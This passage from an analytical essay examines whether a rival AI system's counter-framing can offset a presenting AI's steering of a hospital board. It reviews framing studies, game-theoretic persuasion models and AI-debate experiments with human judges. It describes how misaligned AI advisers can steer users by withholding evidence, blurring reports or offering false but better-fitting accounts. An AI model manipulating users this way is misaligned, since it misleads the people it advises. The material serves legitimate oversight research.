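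This asymmetry creates an awkward case for the measure of steering power. Suppose the presenter opens with lives saved, the rival system answers with deaths, and the board adopts the procedure with 45% probability. If the presenter opens with deaths and the rival system answers with lives saved, the probability is 43%. The presenter had 30 points of steering power when it wrote alone and now has only 2, so the remedy seems to have worked almost perfectly. But in both cases the board ends up close to the 40% it would have reached after reading about deaths alone. The presenter has lost its influence, and the negative wording has kept most of its own. (The hospital's two descriptions also differ in content, so the real asymmetry could be larger or smaller than the one in the surgery experiment.)

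### Why a midpoint need not be correct

Suppose the timing is right, the two descriptions are equally strong, and their effects cancel exactly. It is tempting to conclude that the judgement is now sound. But cancellation is a fact about two pushes, and it says nothing about where they started from. If a sound judgement would put the probability of adoption at *q*, the presenter's description raises it by *b* and the rival framing lowers it by *c*, then averaging the two leaves the board at

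*q* + (*b* − *c*) / 2.

This equals *q* only when the two descriptions mislead by the same amount. If the presenter's description was already fair, *b* is zero, and any effect the rival framing has is error.

The hospital example shows how far off the midpoint can be. If the outcomes stay the same, with 30 more survivors when the procedure works and 170 fewer when it fails, the average result depends only on the chance of failure. At 1%, the procedure saves 28 more people on average. At 5% it saves 20 more, at 15% it makes no difference, and at 20% it leads to 10 more deaths. A board that cares only about the average should adopt the procedure at 1% and refuse it at 20%. But in both cases a presenter could accurately write "30 more lives in the likely case", and a rival system could accurately write "possibly 170 more deaths". If the board splits the difference, it will be equally undecided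 about a very good procedure and a harmful one.

Giving the probabilities would help, but perhaps less than expected. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk. To avoid losing $20, the median answer was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance. To avoid an electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10. The probability mattered much less when the outcome was something people could feel. A vivid account of the emergency room on a bad night might therefore influence people almost as much when the chance is 1% as when it is 20%.

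Journalists call a version of this problem false balance. Derek Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with a series of claims. Some participants also read a comment from an economist on each side. Although these participants had the actual counts, the comments made the disagreement look more even than it was, and they saw less difference between questions on which nearly all the economists agreed and questions on which the panel was split. A procedure that always produces exactly one rival framing also presents one view per side, regardless of how much support each has.

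Compromising between the two descriptions also doesn't reliably lead to the ward trial, which neither mentions. A board that feels torn may well look for a cautious first step and find the trial that way, but it would do so because it was uncertain, not because of anything in the descriptions.

Experiments on framing usually avoid the question of what is correct by comparing people with a control group that read no framing. If opinion after two framings matches the control group's, the framings have cancelled out. This is a reasonable way to measure influence, but earlier news and conversation had already framed the issue for the control group. The record can't settle how much risk the hospital should accept. A midpoint on that question isn't wrong, but it has no special authority, because a board that dislikes risk and one that doesn't could both read the two descriptions fairly and reach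 different verdicts.

### Does competition make people think harder?

Defenders of competing framings reply to the midpoint objection that readers don't simply add two framings together, because a second description leads them to assess messages instead of absorbing them. In Chong and Druckman's theory, a consideration affects an opinion only if the person understands it and has it in mind. People then judge how relevant or convincing it is if they are motivated to, and competition can motivate them. The contrast effect supports this account, since it is hard to explain unless readers were judging the weak argument and not just adding it in. Sniderman and Theriault's finding that people used their principles more when they heard both sides also supports it. The account also fits the view in Druckman's earlier review that people mostly respond to framings by reasoning about them.

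Research on bias gives some independent support. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with firm views on the death penalty evaluate studies of whether it deters murder. People are normally less critical of studies that agree with them. This bias went away when participants were told to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, but not when they were told to be fair and objective. A rival framing gives readers that opposite case, although they may think it through less than if they had to imagine it themselves.

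The closest human precedent for rival framing comes from business planning. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Richard Mason (1969) proposed that managers use the data behind a plan to build a second plan on opposite assumptions, then watch advocates debate the two. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) tested this in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*. Groups of business students worked on a case by Mason's method, by devil's advocacy (in which part of the group criticises a plan without offering another) or by seeking consensus. Judges rated the recommendations from both adversarial methods above those from the consensus groups. Mason's method was also better than devil's advocacy at bringing out sound assumptions. The consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily. A hospital would have to consider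 this if its staff must carry out the decision.

This is better evidence for the proposal than the framing experiments because it measured the quality of the decision, not just whether two effects cancelled. But it is one study, and the students wrote both sides themselves and spent hours on the case. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of the wider literature, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that devil's advocacy did better than relying on a single expert's recommendation, while the advantage of a full counterplan was much less clear. This slightly weakens the case for rival framing, since a critic that lists the presenter's omissions might do as well.

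People can also use harder thinking to defend what they already believe. In an earlier experiment, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Lee Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing and reported that its view had become stronger. Participants examined the evidence, but they looked for flaws mainly in the study they disagreed with. This uneven scrutiny is better established than the polarisation, which may be fragile. The polarisation result relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed, and Guess and Coppock found no such divergence when they returned to the topic.

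Group loyalty can also outweigh the strength of an argument. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013) gave people competing arguments of different strength, along with information about where the parties stood. When the parties were described as moderately divided, people tended to side with the stronger argument. When the parties were described as far apart, people followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and felt more confident in the opinion they reached. A rival framing could have a similar effect on a hospital board if one faction, such as the doctors or the accountants, adopts it as its own.

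A reader who carefully picks the stronger argument may not have picked the better one. Chong and Druckman measured strength by asking people how persuasive an argument seemed, and they warn that a strong framing can rest on exaggeration or symbols rather than a good reason. Neither the growth proposal nor the rally had a correct answer to check people's verdicts against. To tell careful weighing from compromise, an experimenter would have to change the facts while keeping the two descriptions equally strong, for example by giving some boards a 1% risk of failure and others a 20% risk. Verdicts should follow the risk if people weigh what they read, but should be about the same at both risk levels if people split the difference.

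## What theory says about competing persuaders

In the framing experiments, researchers fixed both descriptions in advance. But a presenter that expects a rival may write differently from the start, and the rival system can write with the presenter's aims in mind. Economists model this as a game in which each persuader picks the message that serves it best given what the others do. Competition usually brings out more evidence when the persuaders choose what to reveal. However, if everyone already has the evidence and the persuaders only interpret it, competition can make people ignore evidence they should have used.

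### Persuaders who control the evidence

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011) set out the basic theory in *Bayesian Persuasion*. A sender commits in advance to a rule for investigating and reporting, and must then pass on whatever the rule produces. The receiver knows the rule, updates her beliefs correctly and takes the action that is best for her. The sender can still steer her through its choice of rule.

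Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, so without further evidence the judge convicts. The defence lawyer commits to a report that reads "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. It reads "innocent" in two-thirds of cases (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), and half of those defendants are innocent, so the judge is indifferent between the verdicts. In this example she acquits when indifferent. The lawyer has raised the chance of acquittal from zero to 2/3, although the judge's beliefs are correct throughout. She gets two-thirds of verdicts right, the same as if she had convicted everyone.

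Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a user can gain from a single adviser of this kind. Their user guesses a list of yes-or-no facts and wants as many correct guesses as possible. The AI adviser knows the answers and wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the facts are statistically independent, the user gains nothing over guessing alone, as in the courtroom. If the facts are correlated, she may gain, but at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. Since unaided guessing gets at least half the answers right on average, the adviser can multiply her score by at most 3/2. In an example with six correlated facts, the multiple is 39/31, or about 1.26. These figures are upper limits, and the user may gain much less.

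The defence lawyer's report hides half of the guilty defendants, so a prosecutor who can also commission evidence gains by exposing them. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Competition in Persuasion*. If each sender can add any evidence it likes to what the others reveal, competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. This holds because a sender can add to what the receiver knows but can't take anything away. Competition may still add little, because two senders who want the same verdict have no reason to expose each other.

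The result also depends on how the senders take part. *On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders* (Fei Li and Peter Norman, 2018) shows that an extra sender can reduce the information revealed if the senders speak one after another, can't correlate their evidence, or choose their rules at random. A rival system that answers the presenter speaks after it, so the reassuring theorem doesn't cover this case.

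Opposed aims don't guarantee full disclosure either. Suppose a hospital board has ten wards and will introduce a new procedure in a share of them equal to the probability it assigns to the procedure working. The presenter wants as many wards as possible, and the rival system wants as few as possible. Evidence may raise or lower the board's belief, but the expected change beforehand is zero. If the board starts at 50%, the expected number of wards is five whether it learns everything or nothing. Neither system gains on average by revealing what it knows, so both may stay silent, and the board then introduces the procedure in five wards when the right number is ten or none. Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui (2020) prove that persuaders with exactly opposed aims reveal everything, but only under a technical condition that excludes cases like this one.

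People also reveal less than the theory predicts. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wenhao Wu and Bohan Ye (2023) found that competition did not lead senders in the laboratory to reveal everything. The argument for full revelation requires each sender to work out that withholding information is pointless because its opponent will reveal it, and people may not reason that far. AI systems might do so more reliably, particularly if developers train them against each other.

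In all of these models, wording has no effect, because a receiver who updates correctly treats 90% employment and 10% unemployment as the same fact. The theory therefore applies to what a presenter leaves out, such as the 5% chance of 170 more deaths in the hospital briefing, but not to equivalency framing.

### Persuaders who interpret the same evidence

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a kind of persuasion that is closer to framing. Everyone sees the same facts, and the persuaders offer accounts of what the facts mean. An account, which they call a model, assigns a probability to the observed facts in each possible state of the world. The listener adopts the account that fits the facts best, meaning the one that gives them the highest overall probability, and updates her beliefs as if it were true.

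A false account can beat the true one. In their example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. The same unknown success rate actually applies to every startup, and an investor who starts out thinking every rate equally likely should give the sixth a 57% chance. A persuader claims that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count, which raises the investor's estimate to 80%. Because the persuader placed the change exactly where the failures ended and the successes began, the record has a probability of 8.3% under the false account, compared with 1.7% under the true one, and the investor adopts the false account.

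Persuaders face a limit, however. If a state has prior probability *μ* and an account gives the facts an overall probability *F*, then

belief in the state after adopting the account ≤ *μ* / *F*.

An account that makes the facts unsurprising can't change beliefs much. In another of their examples, an investor who thinks 20% of managed funds are good sees one that had high returns last year. Under his own account, the overall probability of high returns is 35%. A broker needs an account under which high returns are at least that likely, so she can't raise his belief that the fund is good above 20/35, or 57%. If she claims that only good funds have high returns, that probability falls to 20% and the investor rejects the story as too good to be true.

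Competition pushes fit upwards. Suppose the hospital's board thinks there is a 50% chance that the procedure suits the hospital, and the record contains one good trial result from a neighbouring hospital. The true probability of a good result is 0.8 if the procedure is suitable and 0.2 if it isn't. The overall probability of a good result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so after seeing one, the board should be 0.4 / 0.5 = 80% confident that the procedure is suitable. The presenter's aim is to raise that confidence as far as possible, and the rival system's is to lower it as far as possible. They might outbid each other as follows.

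| Account | Good result if suitable | Good result if unsuitable | Fit | Board's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True account | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Presenter's first | 100% | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| Rival's first | 20% | 100% | 60% | 17% |
| Presenter's second | 100% | 30% | 65% | 77% |
| Rival's second | 40% | 100% | 70% | 29% |
| Where the bidding ends | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The rival system might begin by claiming that the neighbouring hospital sent its sickest patients elsewhere because the procedure was failing. Each new account explains the good result slightly better than the last and moves the board's belief closer to its prior of 50%. In the final account, a trial of this kind was bound to look good whether or not the procedure was suitable. No account can fit the result better, so the board returns to 50% and ignores evidence that should have raised its belief to 80%.

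If the board read both sides and ended up with the same opinion as a control group that read neither, the two systems would have removed the effect of the evidence along with the effect of the spin. By the usual comparison with the control group, this would still be a success, and the presenter could no longer steer the board.

An honest third party trying to bring the board to 80% would also struggle, and it could do better with a false account than with the true one. If it claimed that a suitable procedure always produces a good result and an unsuitable one does so a quarter of the time, the board would still reach 80%, but the fit would be 62.5% instead of 50%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that persuaders who want people to hold correct beliefs often have this incentive to give a false account. The rival system's second account in the table would still beat this false one.

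The result requires opposed aims. If both systems wanted the board to adopt, neither would gain by offering an account that lowered its belief. Both could claim that only a suitable procedure ever produces a good result, which fits as well as the true account and moves the board to 100%. (Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the persuader wins ties.)

It also requires a board that will entertain almost any account. Suppose the board knows from other procedures that unsuitable ones produce good trial results at most 40% of the time. In the best-fitting account it will then accept, a suitable procedure produces a good result 100% of the time and an unsuitable one 40%, so the bidding ends with the board 71% confident (1 / 1.4) that the procedure is suitable. A designer could therefore preserve most of what the trial showed by adding background knowledge to the record about how often such trials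 succeed.

Listeners in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model are rather passive. They don't think of accounts themselves, discount biased sources, or become more sceptical because persuaders fitted their accounts to facts they had already seen. The main results still hold, in weaker form, when listeners are more sceptical or average several accounts instead of choosing one. In experiments, Chiara Aina and Florian Schneider found in 2026 that many people rely only on the best-fitting account they hear, which gives some support to the model's central assumption. The theory is not directly about framing, because an account changes what the facts imply, while a frame such as "20 more lives" only selects which facts to present.

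### Facts that rule out a story for good

Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by giving listeners a stricter test and letting persuaders disclose new variables. Persuaders also propose a story about which variables cause which. The listener sees the true data on every variable disclosed so far and rejects any story that conflicts with the correlations. She keeps the story she already believes as long as some extension of it fits the new data.

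Persuaders can't revive a story once the data have ruled it out, because nobody can withdraw a disclosed variable. In a contest over fit, however, a new fact with a clever account attached can always revive a discredited view. The listener's beliefs eventually reach the truth if, for every false causal claim she still believes, some persuader benefits from disclosing the facts that refute it.

True facts can also compel a false belief while other facts remain undisclosed. People with an MBA earn more than people without one. Suppose the degree has no effect on pay, and that ability and social skills lead people both to take the degree and to earn more. A business school wants to persuade an employee that the degree raises pay, so it discloses data on work experience. Experience raises earnings and is unrelated to having an MBA. But among people with equal earnings the two are related, since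 someone who earns a lot with little experience probably has high ability and is therefore more likely to have the degree. If the employee sees only these three variables, the only causal explanation that fits is that experience and the degree both raise earnings, so even an employee who waits until the data rule out every other explanation will accept it.

The employee's employer, who would have to pay for the degree, has a much harder time refuting the claim. Disclosing ability is not enough, because social skills still connect the degree with earnings. The employer must disclose every common cause, and there could be dozens. A persuader needs at most two additional variables to establish a causal link, when suitable ones exist, but may need any number to disprove one. A listener this careful still has some protection against the worst errors, since no selection of variables can persuade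 them that cause and effect run opposite to the truth.

The order of disclosure also matters. Burkovskaya and Starkov add a scholarship lottery, which affects who takes the degree but not what people earn. If the employer speaks first and discloses the lottery results, the data support only the conclusion that high earnings lead people to take MBAs. That conclusion is also false, but it makes the school's argument from work experience useless. Neither side has a reason to correct it, since the employer is satisfied and the truth would not help the school. If the school speaks first, the lottery results are useless to the employer, who must disclose both ability and social skills. An agency that cared only about accuracy could have disclosed those two variables at the start and settled the question.

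In rival framing, the presenter has an advantage because it writes first. Suppose hospitals that use a new procedure have higher survival rates, and the presenter uses other true data to make the procedure look like the cause. The rival system would have to name every factor that affects both the use of the procedure and survival, such as staffing, funding and the mix of patients, but it could name only those it had data on.

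Which theory applies depends on how much evidence the listener has. Burkovskaya and Starkov assume that the listener sees the full statistical relationship between all disclosed variables, with no sampling error. A board with a good statistician and a registry of many thousands of patients might come close to this. But a board with a single trial result has no evidence that could rule a story out, so the contest over fit describes its situation better.

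### Advisers whose biases average out

The most direct theoretical case for using several flawed AI systems returns to persuaders who control evidence. Collina and colleagues ask when a user with several misaligned advisers does as well as she would with one perfectly aligned adviser. Each adviser knows things the user doesn't and cares about what she ends up doing. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility when she takes action *a* and the state of the world is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be the utility of adviser *i*. The condition is that for every action and every state,

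| Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ *ε*.

The weights *w*ᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, the constant *c* shifts the whole scale, and *ε* is the largest error that remains. This means that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities is close to the user's own. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull. No single adviser's utility needs to be close to the user's, and she doesn't need to know the weights.

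The courtroom example shows why this helps. The judge earns 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor earns the same amount as the judge if the judge convicts, the defence lawyer earns it if the judge acquits, and the losing lawyer earns nothing. The two lawyers' payoffs therefore add up to the judge's, and this result holds for a sum as well as an average.

Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer sends the blurred report. On average the judge earns 5/3, the prosecutor 2/3 and the defence lawyer 1. If the prosecutor notices the blurred report and reveals the truth instead, the judge earns 2, the prosecutor 4/3 and the defence lawyer 2/3. The judge's gain of 1/3 equals the lawyers' combined net gain, so at least one lawyer had to benefit from the truth coming out. Because that lawyer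 would disclose it, an outcome that leaves the judge poorly informed can't be stable.

The first theorem generalises this argument. If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action, then in every equilibrium (where no adviser gains by changing only its own rule) her expected utility is at most 2*ε* below what that aligned adviser would give her. The example also shows that the advisers must take each other into account. A presenter trained before anyone planned to add a rival resembles the lawyer who thinks he is alone, so any correction would have to come from the rival.

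Opposition alone does not meet the condition. If the designer rewards the rival system only for verdicts that go against the presenter, its utility is the negative of the presenter's. Any weighted average of the two is then a scaled-down version of the presenter's utility or of its negative, which will not match the preferences of a board that wants the procedure only if it works. The lawyers are useful to the judge because each of them also earns more when the verdict is right. By the same logic, a good rival system would share the board's interest in the outcome but lean the opposite way from the presenter.

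Collina and colleagues motivate the condition with a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours better treatments, but also its sponsor's drug. Since every drug has one manufacturer, the commercial biases can cancel when all the relevant companies take part. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this works and when it fails. Each model adds 0.20 to the value of its own company's drug.

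| Option | Benefit to patient | Company A's adviser | Company B's adviser | Average of advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Drug B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| No drug | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If the patient needs one of the two drugs, the average is the patient's benefit plus 0.10. The constant *c* removes the 0.10, *ε* is zero, and the doctor does as well as she would with an unbiased adviser. But this patient would do best with no drug, and the advisers share an interest in whether she prescribes one at all. The average is 0.70 for drug B and 0.65 for no drug, although the patient's benefit is 0.60 with drug B and 0.65 without it. Other weights don't help, and the smallest possible *ε* is 0.05. If the advisers had evidence that patients like this recover without treatment, neither company would gain by revealing it.

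More companies would dilute this bias, because each one profits only from its own drug. With ten companies, the average would add 0.02 to each drug. But if all the advisers shared a bias and added 0.20 to every drug, perhaps because they had learned from the same industry literature, the average would also add 0.20, however many advisers there were. The smallest *ε* would stay at 0.10, so the theorem would allow a loss of up to 0.20.

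The same problem affects a second argument for the condition, which treats misalignment as noise. Suppose developers aim every model at the user's utility and miss in independent directions that average out to zero. The average of many models then approaches the target. Collina and colleagues show that, to keep the error below *ε* with probability 1 − *δ*, it is enough to have more than

[ln(2 × actions × states) − ln *δ*] / 2*ε*²

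advisers. With three actions, two states, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, that comes to 275. A presenter and one rival are far from this number, so the rival would need a bias that offsets the presenter's by design rather than by luck. If the models share an error, as models with similar training may, the average settles on the wrong target no matter how many there are.

The second theorem drops the assumption that the user is perfectly rational. Instead, she honestly reports her current beliefs in each round of conversation, then chooses better actions more often than worse ones, though not always the best. The theorem also requires the user's and the advisers' information to overlap, so that learning one makes the other less valuable. Under these conditions, the user does nearly as well as if she had all the information. But the guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. Even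 with two possible actions and *ε* at zero, it takes more than a billion billion rounds for the formula to limit the loss to half of the utility scale. This is a worst-case bound, so actual losses could be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

In the third theorem, the user tries out all the advisers and then deals only with the one that serves her best. Her utility is again at most 2*ε* below what an aligned adviser would give her, and this holds without any assumption about how the information is distributed. The advisers compete to be chosen because even the ones she rejects care about what she does. This setup fits a hospital choosing a supplier better than it fits a board reading two descriptions of one decision.

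Collina and colleagues tested whether real models come close to the condition. They asked a language model to score 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its scores as the user's utility, then scored the scenarios again with 100 reworded versions of the prompt. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single version. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was 71%. But the researchers fitted the weights to known answers. A plain average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single version. It should have done well if the versions' errors were independent and centred on the target. This suggests that the versions, which all ran on one underlying model, shared much of their bias.

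They also simulated small markets with up to six advisers, using the rules of the third theorem. In most cases, adding a second adviser brought a significant improvement. That is encouraging for a proposal with a single rival, although two of the three sets of payoffs were artificial.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. Advisers commit to their rules in advance, which is reasonable for AI models whose weights stay fixed after release but less so for systems that keep learning. In the first theorem, the user knows every adviser's rule, draws the correct conclusions from its output and responds optimally. All parties start with the same beliefs, and the advisers reach an equilibrium that can be very hard to compute even in simpler games. The condition must also hold for the advisers actually present, so whoever selects them strongly influences whether their biases cancel.

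For framing, the most important assumption is that the user's utility exists before she hears any advice. If a hospital board decides how much a 5% risk of disaster matters while it reads the two descriptions, there is no fixed utility for the average of the advisers' utilities to approach. Competition between advisers could still correct the board's beliefs about what will happen, but the theorems don't apply when the advisers compete over what the board should want.

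### When the users disagree

The members of a board may want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users who each pick one AI provider. The outcome depends on whether providers can treat users differently. If they can give each user her own version of the model, they compete separately for each user. Every user then does about as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned provider that knew only what all the providers know. This holds if each provider's utility splits into a separate part for each user, and some weighted combination of the providers' parts for a given user comes close to her own utility.

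If every user gets the same model, this condition is no longer enough. The researchers construct an equilibrium in which the models reveal essentially nothing. A provider may withhold information because of what some users would do with it, and all the other users lose it too. A stronger condition, that certain providers' utilities are combinations of the users' utilities, restores the guarantee under some further assumptions. This condition is harder to meet. In a test on American opinion surveys, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the errors were about 40% larger than under the weaker condition. A new user with unusual preferences can also undo the guarantee for everyone when all users share a model, but not when each has her own.

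The theory of interpretation supports the opposite advice. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader does better with private, tailored messages, because people with different prior beliefs find different accounts convincing. With one public message, the persuader may fail to win over two listeners it could have persuaded separately. Personalization helps users when they know what each model tends to reveal and can switch models, but it helps the persuader when listeners judge a story only by how well it fits the evidence. A board reading briefings on a single decision has little chance to learn how either system behaves, so giving every member the same two briefings looks safer.

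## Experiments in which AI advocates argue before human judges

Theories of competing persuaders make assumptions about how readers respond, and real people may respond differently. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies with a single advocate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debates between language models also helped, with human judges reaching up to 88% accuracy on hard reading questions. In both studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Later experiments used judges with opinions of their own, advisers that are usually right, and debaters who use loaded rhetoric.

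### Debate compared with a single advocate

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. In each debate, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false, over three rounds and using sources the researchers supplied. The judge could question either copy. In each consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being right. Judges answered before and after each session, and there were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

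Judges' overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Among judges with mainstream views, it rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debates and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancies. The 15.2% benefit reported in the abstract for these judges is the gap between the two final scores; their accuracy rose by 6.9 points after debates. Sceptics improved after both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. Debate's advantage for sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

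Judges' accuracy rose by about seven points, so they learned something from the exchange and the opposed arguments did not merely cancel out. But for mainstream judges, debate did better than consultancy almost entirely because they were less likely to abandon a correct answer. They gave one up in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, and corrected a wrong answer in about 15% of both.

Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after a debate and worse after a consultancy.

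The experiment is a weaker test of entrenched opinion than it seems, because people's general outlook on COVID-19 made little difference to how accurately they judged these claims. Before the debates, sceptics were only about two points less accurate than people with mainstream views.

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). Each participant judged only one session, so earlier debates could not affect later answers. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). After a consultancy it went from 51% to 49%, a change that chance could easily explain.

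These numbers are less decisive than they look. The study split 507 participants across five human experiments, and judging from the percentages, only about 92 were in the main debate group. That group's starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing. If this was partly bad luck, some of the gain would have appeared when people answered again, even without a debate. The group's final score of 57.6% is about one and a half standard errors above guessing. It is nine points above the consultancy group's final score, which is little more than one standard error.

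Two other groups in the same study also read debates before discussing the question with others, so their accuracy after reading can be compared with the main group's. It rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Combining all three groups, using group sizes inferred from the percentages, gives a rise from about 48% to about 59%. A gain of ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the 16 points in the main group.

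Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. For example, a participant might read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research, and then be asked whether the aircraft in a later accident was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Learning from the debate that commercial supersonic aircraft existed should make this question easier. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, which was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the benefit transfers, but the result is also compatible with no transfer.

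When the researchers combined the judges' separate answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A hospital board that has read both descriptions might therefore benefit from recording each member's vote before the discussion starts.

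In both studies, the two debaters were copies of the same model, so the results don't show how a separately trained opponent would perform. The researchers also assigned the right answer to one of the debaters every time. A presenter and its rival may both leave out the best answer, as happened with the hospital's ward trial, and these experiments can't show what judges do in that case.

### When the first adviser is usually right

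A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a poor stand-in for a presenter, which would presumably be right more often. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to separate the consultancy sessions in which the AI argued for the right answer from those in which it argued for a wrong one. The table shows the share of judges who were correct before and after each kind of session.

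| What the judge heard | All judges | Mainstream views | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for the right answer | 62% → 84% | 63% → 86% | 61% → 82% |
| One AI arguing for the wrong answer | 61% → 37% | 64% → 29% | 58% → 47% |
| Two AIs in debate | 63% → 70% | 64% → 71% | 62% → 69% |

A single adviser could therefore change the chance of a correct verdict by 47 points through its choice of side, although much of this steering power came from the evidence it chose to cite and not from wording. The table also shows that judges with mainstream views did so badly after consultancies because arguments for a falsehood lowered their accuracy by 35 points, compared with 11 for sceptics. Arguments for the truth helped both groups about equally.

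Judges who heard a debate did 33 points better than those who heard only the wrong side, but 14 points worse than those who heard only the right side. Whether an opponent improves the average verdict depends on how often the adviser is right. If it is right in a share *r* of cases, accuracy with the adviser alone is

84*r* + 37(1 − *r*),

which equals debate's 70% when *r* is about 0.7. On these figures, an opponent helps on average if the adviser is right less than 70% of the time and hurts if it is right more often. People who know that an adviser is reliable would probably defer to it more, which would lower the threshold. A hospital might still want an opponent for a more reliable presenter if the few mistakes could be disastrous.

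In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied an adviser slightly above this threshold. They told 192 participants that a language model was right most of the time but not always. Each participant answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. All participants could question the model freely, and half first read an AI-written argument for each possible answer.

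The model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who talked to it were right 73% of the time if they read the opposing arguments and 69% if they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But the arguments did make participants defer less to the model. The odds they gave to its answer rose about threefold over the conversation, compared with about fivefold among participants who hadn't read the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong.

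But their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group trusted the model more and mostly deferred to it. This usually worked because the model was right three times out of four, so extra doubt about it was usually misplaced.

Even with help, participants found it hard to catch the model's mistakes. The model was wrong on 192 of the questions, and participants reached the right answer on 72 of those. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by asking in different ways, or both. Drawing out contradictions would work less well on a model that is wrong but consistent.

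This was a limited test of opposition because neither argument responded to the other. In the shorter published version of the study, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) stress that they did not test debates with several turns.

Decision aids that challenge the user involve the same trade-off. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) had 402 people judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group worked alone, and another received a recommendation from an AI model with an explanation. A third group used a system that questioned their reasoning by asking how confident they would be if they added or dropped a reason, and by pointing out evidence for a different price. The system never showed its prediction, but the researchers could still check whether people ended up agreeing with it.

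People whose reasoning the system had questioned agreed with the AI model 54% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 67% for people who saw a recommendation. When the model was right, people who had been questioned failed to follow it 28% of the time, compared with 20% for those who saw a recommendation. Because the model was right on eight of every ten houses, the added caution did more harm than good on average, although the two groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Unlike the recommendation, the questioning did not make people significantly more accurate than those who worked alone.

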